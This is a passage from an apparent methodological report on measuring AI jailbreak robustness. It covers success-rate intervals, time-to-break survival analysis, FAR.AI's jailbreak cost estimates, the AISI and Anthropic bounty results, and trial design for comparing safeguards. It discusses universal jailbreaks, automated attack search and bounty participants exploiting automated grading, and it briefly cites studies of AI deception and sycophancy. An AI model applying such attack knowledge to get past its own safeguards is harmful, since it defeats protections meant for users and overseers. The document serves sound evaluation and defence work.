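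Gray Swan has repeated the contest in a new format, with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed an early round with 464 participants. After removing exact duplicates, they counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a rate of 3.2%. They describe the contributions as following a Pareto distribution, in which a few people account for much of the total, and acknowledge that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

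Their intervals do not appear to allow for this. For attacks on agents that use software tools, they report a success rate of 4.82% with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%, which is about what 90,000 independent attempts would give. Across the whole contest, participants averaged 585 attempts. A correlation (ρ) of 0.01 between one participant's attempts would matter little if each person made ten, but with 585 it produces a design effect of 6.8, so the 271,588 attempts are worth about 40,000 independent ones. If a tenth of the participants had made half the attempts, the same ρ would reduce the effective number to about 16,000.

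Dziemian and colleagues argue that the differences in success rates reflect the models themselves, because most models faced between 130 and 160 people and the rates showed no clear relation to that number. The contest also hid the models' names, which should have spread the attackers more evenly. But models that faced the same number of attackers may not have faced equally skilled ones. When a few people produce most of the successes, a model's success rate depends partly on how much time those people spent on it.

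### Twenty participants and 14 ambiguous outcomes

Smaller studies often have the further difficulty that some outcomes are neither clear successes nor clear failures. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 South Korean graduates of regional universities to get chatbots to produce stereotypes about such graduates. In 45-minute sessions, they made 82 attempts and judged 52 to be successes, 16 failures and 14 ambiguous.

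Leaving out the ambiguous attempts gives a success rate of 52 out of 68, or 76%. That is right only if the ambiguous attempts would have split in the same proportion as the others, which nobody knows. Counting them all as failures gives 63%, and counting them all as successes gives 80%. The success rate for these attempts lies within that range, provided that the other 68 judgements are correct.

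Sampling uncertainty widens the range to between 53%, the lower Wilson limit for 52 successes in 82 attempts, and 88%, the upper limit for 66 in 82. Clustering widens it further, but less than in the exercise, because each person made only 4.1 attempts on average. If ρ were again 0.38 and everyone had made the same number of attempts, the 82 attempts would be worth about 38 independent ones, and the range would run from 47% to 90%. For learning about a pool of attackers, it is better to have more people make fewer attempts each.

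The study has other limits as a source of success rates, and an interval does not account for them. Participants judged their own attempts. They also chose which chatbot to attack, so the rate does not describe any single system. They improved markedly after a first success, so the order of attempts matters. Kim and colleagues were mainly studying the psychological effects on participants, and these design choices were reasonable for that purpose.

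The study also shows how hard it is to learn what makes someone a good attacker. Participants who were more sensitive to bias tended to have more successes, with a correlation of 0.49. But because there were only 20 participants, the approximate 95% interval is wide, from 0.06 to 0.77, so the relationship could be strong or almost absent.

### Near-duplicate attacks and FAR.AI's correction

Attacks can be even more alike than attempts by the same person usually are. In the contest analysed by Dziemian and colleagues, the largest group of near-identical successful attacks contained 63 entries. One person wrote them all, and they worked on 21 goals and nine models. The researchers had removed exact copies from their data, but an attack that differed by a few words still counted as new.

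Timm and colleagues faced this problem at FAR.AI, where a program assembled attacks from a list of 67 techniques. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two attacks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out techniques common to every attack. Each attack v also has a weight w_v, the estimated chance that it would pass both a quick screen and a full test. With r_uv as the overlap between attacks u and v, the effective number of distinct successful attacks is

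N_eff = (Σ w_v)² / Σ Σ w_u w_v r_uv

where the double sum covers every pair, including each attack with itself (an overlap of 1). If the attacks have nothing in common, only the terms for each attack with itself remain, and N_eff becomes the ordinary effective number for unequal weights. Timm and colleagues divide that ordinary number by N_eff to get a redundancy factor, which they use to adjust their cost estimates.

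If ten equally weighted attacks all overlap pairwise by 0.5, N_eff is 100/55, or about 1.8, and the redundancy factor is 5.5. The design effect formula gives the same factor, 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, with overlap in techniques replacing correlation in outcomes.

That substitution is the correction's weak point, because two attacks may share most of their techniques and still fail on different goals, or share none of them and exploit the same flaw. An evaluator with enough results could test the substitution by measuring how often pairs of attacks succeed on the same goals. Even so, the correction is much better than counting every variant as a separate discovery.

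Timm and colleagues also compared 1,000 randomly assembled attacks with 500 that one experienced red-teamer assembled from the same techniques. Against Grok 4.5, universal jailbreaks made up 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, they made up 1.8% and 46%. The interval for the expert's 77% against Grok 4.5 (385 of 500) is narrow, about 73% to 81%, but it describes only this one person's attacks and doesn't measure how much experts differ.

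### AI attackers

An automated attacker counts as one attacker, however many attempts it makes. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of attacker matters. The researchers paired language models as attackers and targets in more than 600 combinations, using four attack methods and 50 harmful goals, with up to 25 attempts per goal. For each pair, they kept the result of the most successful method.

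Better general-purpose models were better attackers. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For a fixed target, the researchers modelled success with an S-shaped curve:

logit(success rate) = α + β × (attacker's capability − target's capability)

They estimated α and β separately for each target. Across targets, attack success fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, and quickly once the target's score was higher. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, so safety training can matter more than general ability.

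A low success rate from an automated test may mean only that the attacker was weaker than the target. An evaluator should name the attacker model and repeat the test when a stronger one becomes available, because the old rate can underestimate how often the new attacker would succeed, even if the target hasn't changed.

The 600 combinations are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse 22 attackers from five model families. Panfilov and colleagues extended their curve to predict that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. They represented human skill by a score of 0.898 on MMLU-Pro, far above the roughly 0.62 scored by the strongest attacker in their data. MMLU-Pro also tests academic knowledge, which is a doubtful measure of a person's skill at attacking. AISI's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model than any in the study,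 is another reason to be cautious about the prediction.

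## Reading hours, cost and time to the first break

AISI's staff needed a few hours to develop their jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Evaluators of strong safeguards often report effort this way, because a success rate can mislead when an attacker is searching for a reusable method. Suppose an expert fails 500 times while working out an attack, then finds one that works on almost any request. If the expert stops there, the attack success rate is 0.2%. If the expert then uses the jailbreak successfully on another 499 requests, the rate is 50%, although the system and the work needed to break it haven't changed.

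AISI found universal jailbreaks in 100% of the systems it tested, but some took more hours to break than others, so the share of systems broken doesn't reflect how much work each one took.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concentrates on universal jailbreaks because serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would have to do far more work. The effort needed to find one reusable jailbreak is therefore a reasonable measure of how much the safeguards slow such an attacker down.

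Evaluators measure effort in several units. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and FAR.AI converts effort into dollars.

### Tests that stop before a break

The time to first break is the effort an attacker spends before first meeting the success criterion. The evaluator has to state whether this is measured in working hours or calendar time, whether it counts one person's hours or the whole team's, and whether it includes preparation.

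Testing often stops before anyone succeeds. Statisticians then call the time to the first break censored, because the evaluator knows only that a break would have taken longer than the test. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, researchers followed AI agents for up to 20 steps and recorded when each one first took an action that ended its run. For agents that never took that action, the time is censored at 20 steps.

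Leaving out censored times makes a system look weaker than it is. Suppose six testers of equal skill attack a system separately, for up to ten hours each. Three break it, after 2, 5 and 9 hours. One leaves after 4 hours without breaking it, and the other two fail after the full ten hours. The three successful times average 5.3 hours, but that average excludes the 24 hours that the other three testers spent.

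*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes the same problem in software that detects cyber attacks. The researchers wanted to know how long exceptions to the detection rules stay in place. An earlier measure covered only exceptions that had been removed, so it could not show how many were permanent. The researchers instead followed every exception from the day it was added.

### The constant-rate model

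The simplest way to use both kinds of time is to assume that breaks occur at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per hour, however long the tester has already worked. Then

chance of no break in t hours = e^(−λt)

and the average time to a break is 1/λ. Each break multiplies the probability of the observed data by λ, and each hour of testing, successful or not, multiplies it by e^(−λ). With d breaks in T total hours, the probability is proportional to λ^d × e^(−λT), which is highest at

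estimated rate = d / T

The six testers worked 40 hours in total and produced three breaks, so the estimated rate is 0.075 breaks per hour, or one every 13 hours. Those 13 hours are two and a half times the average of the successful times. The estimate is very uncertain: under a Poisson model, the usual one for rare events, the exact 95% interval for the expected count is 0.62 to 8.77 breaks in 40 hours, or roughly one every 65 hours to one every 5.

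With no breaks, the estimate is zero and only an upper bound is useful. Setting e^(−λT) to 5% gives

upper bound ≈ 3 / T per hour

This is the rule of three with hours in place of attempts, and it is a one-sided 95% bound.

### What 3,000 clean hours allow

After 3,000 hours without a break, the bound is one break per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a tester who works for a week or two would probably find no breaks, but a popular system could easily attract 100,000 hours of attacks after release, which would produce about 100.

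| True rate | Chance that 3,000 hours stay clean | Breaks expected in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 5% | 100 |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 74% | 10 |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 97% | 1 |
| 1 per 1,000,000 hours | 99.7% | 0.1 |

The clean record is weak evidence against the first row and hardly distinguishes the other three. Yet outsiders would almost certainly break the system in the second row, while their chance of breaking it is 63% in the third and 10% in the fourth.

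A developer who wanted 95% confidence that outsiders had less than a 5% chance of finding a break in 100,000 hours would need about 5.8 million hours of testing without finding one, which is more than any team of human experts could supply.

A Bayesian calculation gives a direct forecast, but the result depends on the prior. If all rates are equally plausible beforehand, the chance of no break in the next M hours, after T hours without one, is T/(T + M). For T = 3,000 and M = 100,000 that is 3%, so the chance of at least one break is 97%. With the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on low rates, it is 83%. Both calculations assume that outsiders are as productive per hour as the testers were.

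### When some hours are worth more than others

Attackers learn as they work, so 30 people working for 100 hours each are more likely to find a break than 3,000 people working for one hour each. The constant-rate model treats the two as equivalent. Suppose a person's chance of finding a break in the next hour grows in proportion to the time they have already spent. If breaks are rare, one person working for 100 hours is then 100 times as likely to find one as a group of 100 people working for one hour each. A large crowd of casual attackers can therefore log many hours in total without anyone reaching the later hours, when breaks are more likely.

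Fatigue instead lowers the break rate over time, since people try their best ideas first and then run out. A mixture of skills can look like fatigue even if nobody tires. If half the testers break a system at a rate of one per hour and the other half at one per 100 hours, the average rate starts at about 0.5 per hour. After five hours, nearly all the skilled testers have succeeded and stopped, and the average rate among those still working is below 0.02 per hour.

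Testing hours provide less evidence when people try the same ideas. If 100 people spend their first ten hours on the same well-known techniques, those 1,000 hours may provide little more evidence than ten hours from one person. If this overlap made 3,000 hours without a break equivalent to only 300 independent hours, the upper bound on the break rate would rise from one per 1,000 hours to one per 100.

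Survival curves drop the assumption of a constant rate. A survival curve shows the share of testers still without a break at each point in time. The standard method, named after Kaplan and Meier, multiplies the shares that got past each break. For the six testers:

| Hour of break | Testers still at work without a break | Share of them who broke the system | Estimated share without a break afterwards |
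|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1/6 | 83% |
| 5 | 4 | 1/4 | 62.5% |
| 9 | 3 | 1/3 | 42% |

The tester who left after 4 hours counts at hour 2 but not at hour 5, so the method uses all the hours that person worked and no others. It assumes that testers who leave would have done as well as those who stay. If they leave because they are stuck, the curve falls too fast and makes the system look weaker than it is.

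The median time to a break is when the curve falls to 50%, which is 9 hours here. With strong safeguards, the curve may never fall that far, leaving no median to estimate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* had this problem and instead reported the curve's values at fixed times and a restricted mean, which is the area under the curve up to a chosen time limit. For the six testers, the restricted mean over the first ten hours is 7.4 hours.

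*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies the same idea to attacks on AI agents, counting strategies tried instead of hours. It uses the area under the opposite curve, which shows the share of attacks that have succeeded so far, to distinguish systems that end with similar success rates but break at different speeds.

Researchers can also model the rate directly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency* gives every step its own baseline chance of the event and estimates how much each experimental condition raises or lowers that chance. In red teaming, the conditions could include a tester's experience or the version of the safeguards. Estimating their effects requires many breaks, and a test of strong safeguards may produce one or none.

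### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known comparison of this kind is in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One system took 10 minutes to break, and another, released six months later, took more than 7 hours. AISI describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort.

Each system's time comes from a single break. AISI's caption refers to "an expert red-teamer", but AISI doesn't state how many people worked on either system or whether anyone tried and failed. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same two systems, the AISI researcher Xander Davies calls time to break "a pretty rough metric" and says that AISI is working on better ones.

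Under the constant-rate model, a single time to first break from each of two systems gives only a very rough estimate of the ratio of their average times. If the systems are equally strong, the chance that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is 1/(1 + r). For r = 39 that is 2.5%, and the chance that the first takes at least 39 times as long as the second is also 2.5%. The 95% interval for the true ratio of average times therefore runs from the observed ratio divided by 39 to the observed ratio multiplied by 39. For an observed ratio of 40, the interval is about 1 to 1,600.

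So the two times barely rule out that the systems were equally hard to break, and they give almost no information about the size of any improvement. AISI also chose this pair as an example from its work on more than 30 systems. Among ten independent pairs of equally strong systems, there would be a 39% chance that the times in at least one pair differed by a factor of 40 or more in either direction.

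The interval may be too wide, because expert times may vary less than the constant-rate model implies. If every jailbreak required four separate discoveries of equal average difficulty, the interval would run from about 9 to 177. The constant-rate model would give the same interval for four independent searches per system with a 40-fold ratio between their average times. But one time per system isn't enough to estimate how much such times vary.

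A more basic problem is that the two times cover different kinds of work. In the first system, the expert found and applied a vulnerability that was already public and that, according to Davies, the team already knew about. In the second, the expert had to invent a new attack. The 10 minutes exclude the work of discovering the first attack, and if someone published the second attack, breaking that system might also take minutes.

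But AISI has better evidence than the ratio for its conclusion that some safeguards have improved. The need for a new attack suggests that the public ones no longer worked, which is a meaningful change however long the new one took to invent. AISI also has a plausible explanation, since several companies had added layers of safeguards, especially against biological misuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) compares a model with and without one such layer, a set of filters that screen inputs and outputs. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

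Davies also reports that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, which fits the explanation that developers had concentrated on biology. For recent models from different companies, Davies gives times between about 30 minutes and 5 hours. This range is weak evidence on its own that the models differ in strength, because the break times of two equally strong models would differ by a factor of ten or more about 18% of the time.

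AISI attributes the progress to developers' investment rather than to models becoming more capable. In data from the contest it ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The evidence makes it likely that some systems really improved, but it doesn't support a figure of 40.

### The Constitutional Classifiers bounty

In early 2025, Anthropic published the results of a much larger test of its filters, in which no one found a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that 800 people applied and 405 received invitations. The researchers counted 183 participants as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions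 about weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000 per report.

Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When the researchers required the same detail as that model, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

Anthropic described the effort as more than 3,000 hours, but the researchers' average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated usage logs against participants' self-reported hours, which they warn may be too high. Over that interval, the upper bound on the rate of universal jailbreaks falls from about 0.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 hours.

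The count of zero also depends on excluding one report. It at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced the result to a mistake in how they had deployed the filters, which let some text through after a filter had flagged it. Excluding the report makes sense in a test of the filters, but it should be counted when testing whether outsiders could break the whole system. One break in 3,000 hours raises the upper bound to 1.6 per 1,000 hours.

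Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the automated grading rather than the safeguards, so some of the hours did not go into attacking the safeguards. The prototype was also too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44% of normal traffic to Anthropic's chatbot.

Anthropic then put a less restrictive version online for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline.

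One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is a rate of 0.27 per 1,000 hours, with an interval from 0.007 to 1.5. The bounty found no universal jailbreaks, but that result did not rule out a rate of 0.27, so the two results are compatible even before allowing for the different filters and questions.

The timing is harder to reconcile with a constant rate. If participants had spread their effort evenly over the week, the chance of all four completions falling in the last two days would be (2/7)^4, or 0.7%. After five days without a completion, the 3/T bound would have allowed an average of at most 1.2 completions over the remaining two days. At that average, the chance of four or more is 3%.

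The late cluster makes sense because participants had to work through the levels in order, an automated grader gave them quick feedback, and Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, so participants could keep learning about the same system. A bound calculated on the fifth day would have applied only to further hours like those already spent, but the later hours were more productive.

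### FAR.AI's prices

In July 2026, FAR.AI measured the effort of its automated search in dollars. Timm and colleagues estimated an average cost of $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost for those models above $14,000.

The two lower prices are total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, the reciprocal of the constant-rate estimate. The random search found 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the prices imply total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000, respectively. If the 18 were independent, the 95% interval for Gemini's price would run from about $180 to $470. Many of the attacks share techniques, so the real uncertainty is larger.

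Timm and colleagues also calculated a price for an attacker who wants only one jailbreak and wants to be sure that it is reliable:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

This attacker tries each candidate attack on eight requests. Only candidates that succeed on at least four get the full test of 103 requests, a number chosen to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. The last factor includes the correction for near-duplicate attacks.

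The price depends on the definition used. For cyber attacks on Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a price of $24, while the calculation for a single reliable jailbreak gives $206. An attacker who skipped the quick screen would pay $954. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so their prices are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend. The prices also leave out labour and the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit.

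For models where no universal jailbreak was found, the cost formula would divide by zero. Timm and colleagues followed the rule of three and replaced the zero with three, which gave a lower bound of $14,200. They describe this as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much if a jailbreak exists. But the formula estimates an average cost, and some attackers would spend less. If the average were exactly $14,200 and each candidate had the same chance of working, a tenth of attackers would succeed for under $1,500.

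The bound is also the same, $14,200, for every combination of model and subject without a universal jailbreak, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The formula includes each model's price per attempt, so the bounds should normally differ. Timm and colleagues seem to have applied a common ceiling. The figure therefore can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

### The universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol

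On 3 August, a few days after FAR.AI launched the leaderboard, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the most recent universal jailbreak of an advanced model had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyber attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had withstood attack. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive and a co-author of its technical report, so the claim deserves attention. But the article does not state who found the jailbreak, when, or how long it took.

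AISI's finding may well predate FAR.AI's test. Citing OpenAI's system card, the security vendor Penligent reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours. OpenAI published the card on 9 July, and FAR.AI's results date from the week of 13 July. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks AISI reported, though AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

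The available evidence therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attacks in July but failed to in August. It does suggest that FAR.AI's price doesn't indicate what experts can do. AISI's experts could study how the system responded and change their approach, which was impossible with FAR.AI's fixed attacks.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, whereas AISI had found one in six hours. OpenAI updated the safeguards after AISI's test, and The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. FAR.AI may therefore have faced stronger safeguards than AISI did.

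### What a clean record bounds

A clean record limits how often the same kind of attacker, working in the same way on the same version of the system, would succeed by the same criterion. To apply it to outsiders, an evaluator needs one more number, r, the productivity of an outsider's hour relative to a tester's. After T clean hours, the upper bound on the number of breaks in M outside hours is then about

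3 × r × M / T

With 3,000 hours of testing without a break and 100,000 hours of outside attack, the bound is 10 breaks if outsiders are a tenth as productive as the testers and 500 if they are five times as productive. The evaluator can't estimate this ratio, r, from the clean record and has to get it from tests with different kinds of attackers.

The value of r can be very large when the original test used weak or fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

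The bound also covers only the kind of break the testers were looking for. Even if they search for a long time and find no universal jailbreak, narrow ones may still exist, like the alleged cyber jailbreak that preceded the suspension of Fable 5.

Within those limits, a record with no breaks can still be strong evidence. If a group of testers could break a system once every 7 hours on average, their chance of working 3,000 hours without breaking it would be practically zero, even if shared ideas made those hours equivalent to only 300 independent ones. So when experts need just 7 hours to break a system that a crowd attacked for 3,000 hours without success, luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If both groups faced the same system and success criterion, the experts were far more productive.

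## Planning the trials and comparing two systems

AISI, FAR.AI and the entrants in Anthropic's bounties worked under different rules, so anyone comparing their results has to guess how much of any difference comes from the attackers and how much from the systems. An evaluator who wants to compare two systems can avoid most of this guesswork by planning a single trial that covers both.

### The decision and the costlier mistake

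Suppose a developer has built new safeguards and must decide whether to replace the old ones. Trials comparing the two may show a difference that is due to chance, or miss a real one. By convention, evaluators accept a 5% chance of a false alarm (the significance level) and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a stated size (the power).

These defaults treat a false alarm as worse than a miss, but for safeguards a miss may be worse. A false alarm about a new weakness leads to a retest, while a missed weakness reaches every user. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, describe a dispute among statisticians over whether to lower the default significance level to 0.5% for new discoveries or to justify the level case by case from the consequences of each error. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adopts 0.5% for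 novel causal claims. For a release decision, basing the level on the consequences seems better. A developer who mainly fears missing a weakness could keep the 5% level and raise the power to 95%.

The evaluator also needs to name the smallest difference that would change the decision. Otherwise, readers can easily mistake "no significant difference" for "no difference". If attackers break each of two systems on 2 of 20 attempts, the observed difference is zero, but the 90% interval still extends to the new system being 17 percentage points worse. A developer who wants to claim that the new safeguards are no weaker has to state a tolerable margin in advance and show that the interval excludes anything worse.

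The trial's rules can also guard against the more harmful mistake, underestimating the danger. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), red-teamers may pick the easiest requests, take them in any order and resubmit as often as they like within a rate limit, and they see their score each time. Real attackers have less freedom, so the trial probably overstates the danger. That suits a release decision, but the rate is a poor estimate of ordinary misuse.

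### What small comparisons can detect

Suppose attackers succeed on 5 of 10 attempts against one system and 1 of 10 against another. Fisher's exact test fixes the total at six successes and computes how often they would split at least this unevenly if they fell at random among the 20 attempts. There are 38,760 ways to place them, and 5,460 of those put five or six on the same system. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.14, well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

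The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 68 points, so the systems could be equally strong or very different. With ten attempts each, 5 successes against 0 would be statistically significant (p = 0.03), but 6 against 1 would narrowly miss significance (p = 0.06). Even if the true rates were 50% and 10%, a trial this small would find a significant difference only about 30% of the time.

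For 80% power at the 5% level, an approximate formula is

attempts per system ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The last column of the table multiplies the result by 1.9, the design effect when each attacker makes ten attempts with a correlation of 0.1.

| True rates | Independent attempts per system | With ten attempts per attacker |
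|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 17 | 32 |
| 20% and 10% | 196 | 373 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 | 820 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,316 | 4,400 |

Fisher's test needs slightly more attempts, about 220 per system, to distinguish 20% from 10%. With the correlation of 0.38 from the eight-attacker exercise, the 196 attempts would increase to about 860, or 86 attackers per system.

Two published studies illustrate these sample-size requirements. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had 200 observations per group for each model, enough to detect a difference such as 20% versus 10%. Its power was only 42% to 80% for individual models but exceeded 99% with six models pooled. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) calculated a required sample of 138 before collecting data. That number fits a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only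 one direction. A two-sided test with the same settings would need 175 per group.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) argues that such formulas fail for repeated queries to a language model and recommends simulation instead. The evaluator assumes plausible rates and a plausible spread of skill, generates a thousand simulated trials of the planned size, and analyses each one as planned. The power is the share of simulated trials in which the analysis detects the assumed difference. This share depends on the assumed spread, so it's worth trying several values.

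### Spending a fixed budget

An evaluator with a fixed budget can recruit more attackers or ask each one for more attempts. If c is the cost of adding an attacker divided by the cost of one attempt, and ρ is the correlation between attempts by the same attacker, the average rate is most precise with about

attempts per attacker = √[c × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

Suppose the budget is 120 hours. Recruiting and training an attacker takes 4 hours and an attempt takes half an hour, so c is 8. The best number of attempts per attacker is then about 4 if ρ is 0.38 and about 12 if ρ is 0.05.

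| Attempts each | Attackers | Total attempts | Effective attempts, ρ = 0.38 | Effective attempts, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 37 | 70 |
| 10 | 13 | 130 | 29 | 90 |
| 32 | 6 | 192 | 15 | 75 |

When ρ is 0.38, the plan with the most attempts is the least informative. Ten attempts each is a sensible compromise when ρ is unknown, since it does fairly well in both columns. These numbers apply only to the average one-attempt rate, because measuring a 30-attempt rate still takes 30 attempts per person.

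The same reasoning applies to goals and repeats. If trying a new goal takes no more time or money than repeating an old one, one attempt at each of many goals gives the most precise average. Adding attackers doesn't make up for having few goals. Suppose true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points between attackers and 20 points between goals. Ignoring chance variation in single attempts, 20 attackers on five goals give a standard error of 9.6 points. Using 80 attackers lowers it only to 9.1, but using 20 goals lowers it to 5.6. A pilot can provide estimates of the two standard deviations, and the mixed models in NIST's AI 800-3 report estimate this kind of breakdown of variation.

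### Letting each attacker try both systems

In a crossover trial, each attacker tries both systems in random order. The evaluator then analyses the difference within each person, so stable differences in skill largely cancel. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015) explain in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* that, in theory, a crossover needs only half as many participants as a trial with separate groups to reach the same precision, and usually fewer still, because one person's results vary less than results from different people.

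For example, suppose eight attackers make ten attempts at each system. They succeed 8, 6, 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times against the old system and, in the same order, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 0 times against the new one. The success rates are 35% and 20%. Treating the results as if they came from 16 different people gives a 95% interval of −10 to 40 points for the 15-point difference. Using each attacker's own difference between the two systems narrows the interval to 4 to 26 points.

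Goals can be paired in the same way. Suppose an automated attacker tries 100 goals on both systems and achieves 20 on both, 10 only on the old system and 2 only on the new one. If the systems were equally strong, the 12 goals with different outcomes would split at least this unevenly about 4% of the time. Fisher's test on the totals, 30 against 22, doesn't use the pairing and gives a p-value above 0.2. Arawjo recommends paired comparisons for this reason.

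The main danger is carryover, because attackers learn from the first system they attack. Suppose the true attack success rate is 15 points higher on the old system than on the new one. If practice adds 10 points to whichever system comes second, the measured gap is 5 points among people who started with the old system and 25 among people who started with the new one, and the average is still 15. But if practice on the new system adds 20 points and practice on the old one adds only 5, the gaps become 10 and 35 points, and the average is 22.5.

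The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed suggests that carryover between models is often lopsided like this. When they replayed successful attacks, the 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5. Someone who tests the stronger system first may therefore carry over much more to the second system than someone who starts with the weaker one.

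Drug trials leave a gap between treatments so that the first can wear off, but a gap won't make people forget a jailbreak. Li and colleagues warn that testing for carryover, then keeping only the first half of the data if it appears, biases the result. The evaluator should therefore choose between a crossover and separate groups beforehand. A crossover works well when attackers get different goals for each system and have little time to develop reusable methods. If they are searching for a universal jailbreak, separate randomly assigned groups are safer.

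With three or more systems, a Latin square puts each system in each position in the testing order equally often, as *Experimental designs for small randomised clinical trials* describes. If attackers share methods, the evaluator should randomise whole teams, although this usually requires more participants, according to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*.

### Hiding the systems' names

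Attackers who know which system is supposed to be stronger may give up on it sooner, or try harder for the prestige of breaking it. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed hid the models' names and in effect chose each participant's default model at random. But participants could switch freely, and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts while Opus 4.5 received 12,000. A planned comparison should therefore hide the names and also assign the time or number of attempts per system. Some attackers will still recognise a model by its style, so the evaluator can ask them at the end to guess which system was which.

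Judges should not know which system produced a response, since that knowledge could sway borderline cases. The evaluator can remove names, mix the responses from both systems and have them graded in random order. A language model used as a judge may still score one system's style higher when the names are hidden. Arawjo found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many numerical measures of agreement the risk is highest when the judge and human graders agree almost perfectly. The evaluator should therefore correct for judge errors even when agreement is high, which requires a random hand-labelled sample from each system.

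### How stopping changes the final share

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success per attempt and stops at the first success. The share of attempts that succeed is 100% if the first attempt works, 50% if the second does, and so on. Averaged over many such attackers, this share is 26%.

Pooling everyone's attempts removes that bias if all attackers are equally good, but not if they differ. Suppose half of a large group succeeds on 50% of attempts and the other half on 5%, so the average rate is 27.5%:

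| Stopping rule | Average attempts, strong attacker | Average attempts, weak attacker | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts each | 10 | 10 | 27.5% |
| Stop at the first success | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Give up after five failures in a row | 62 | 5.8 | 46% |

Weak attackers make more of the attempts when people stop at their first success, and strong attackers make more when people give up after a run of failures. The systems and people are the same in every row. The simplest way to prevent this imbalance is to fix the number of attempts per person. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should record each person's attempts and reason for stopping, and estimate each person's success rate separately.

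### Looking at results before the end

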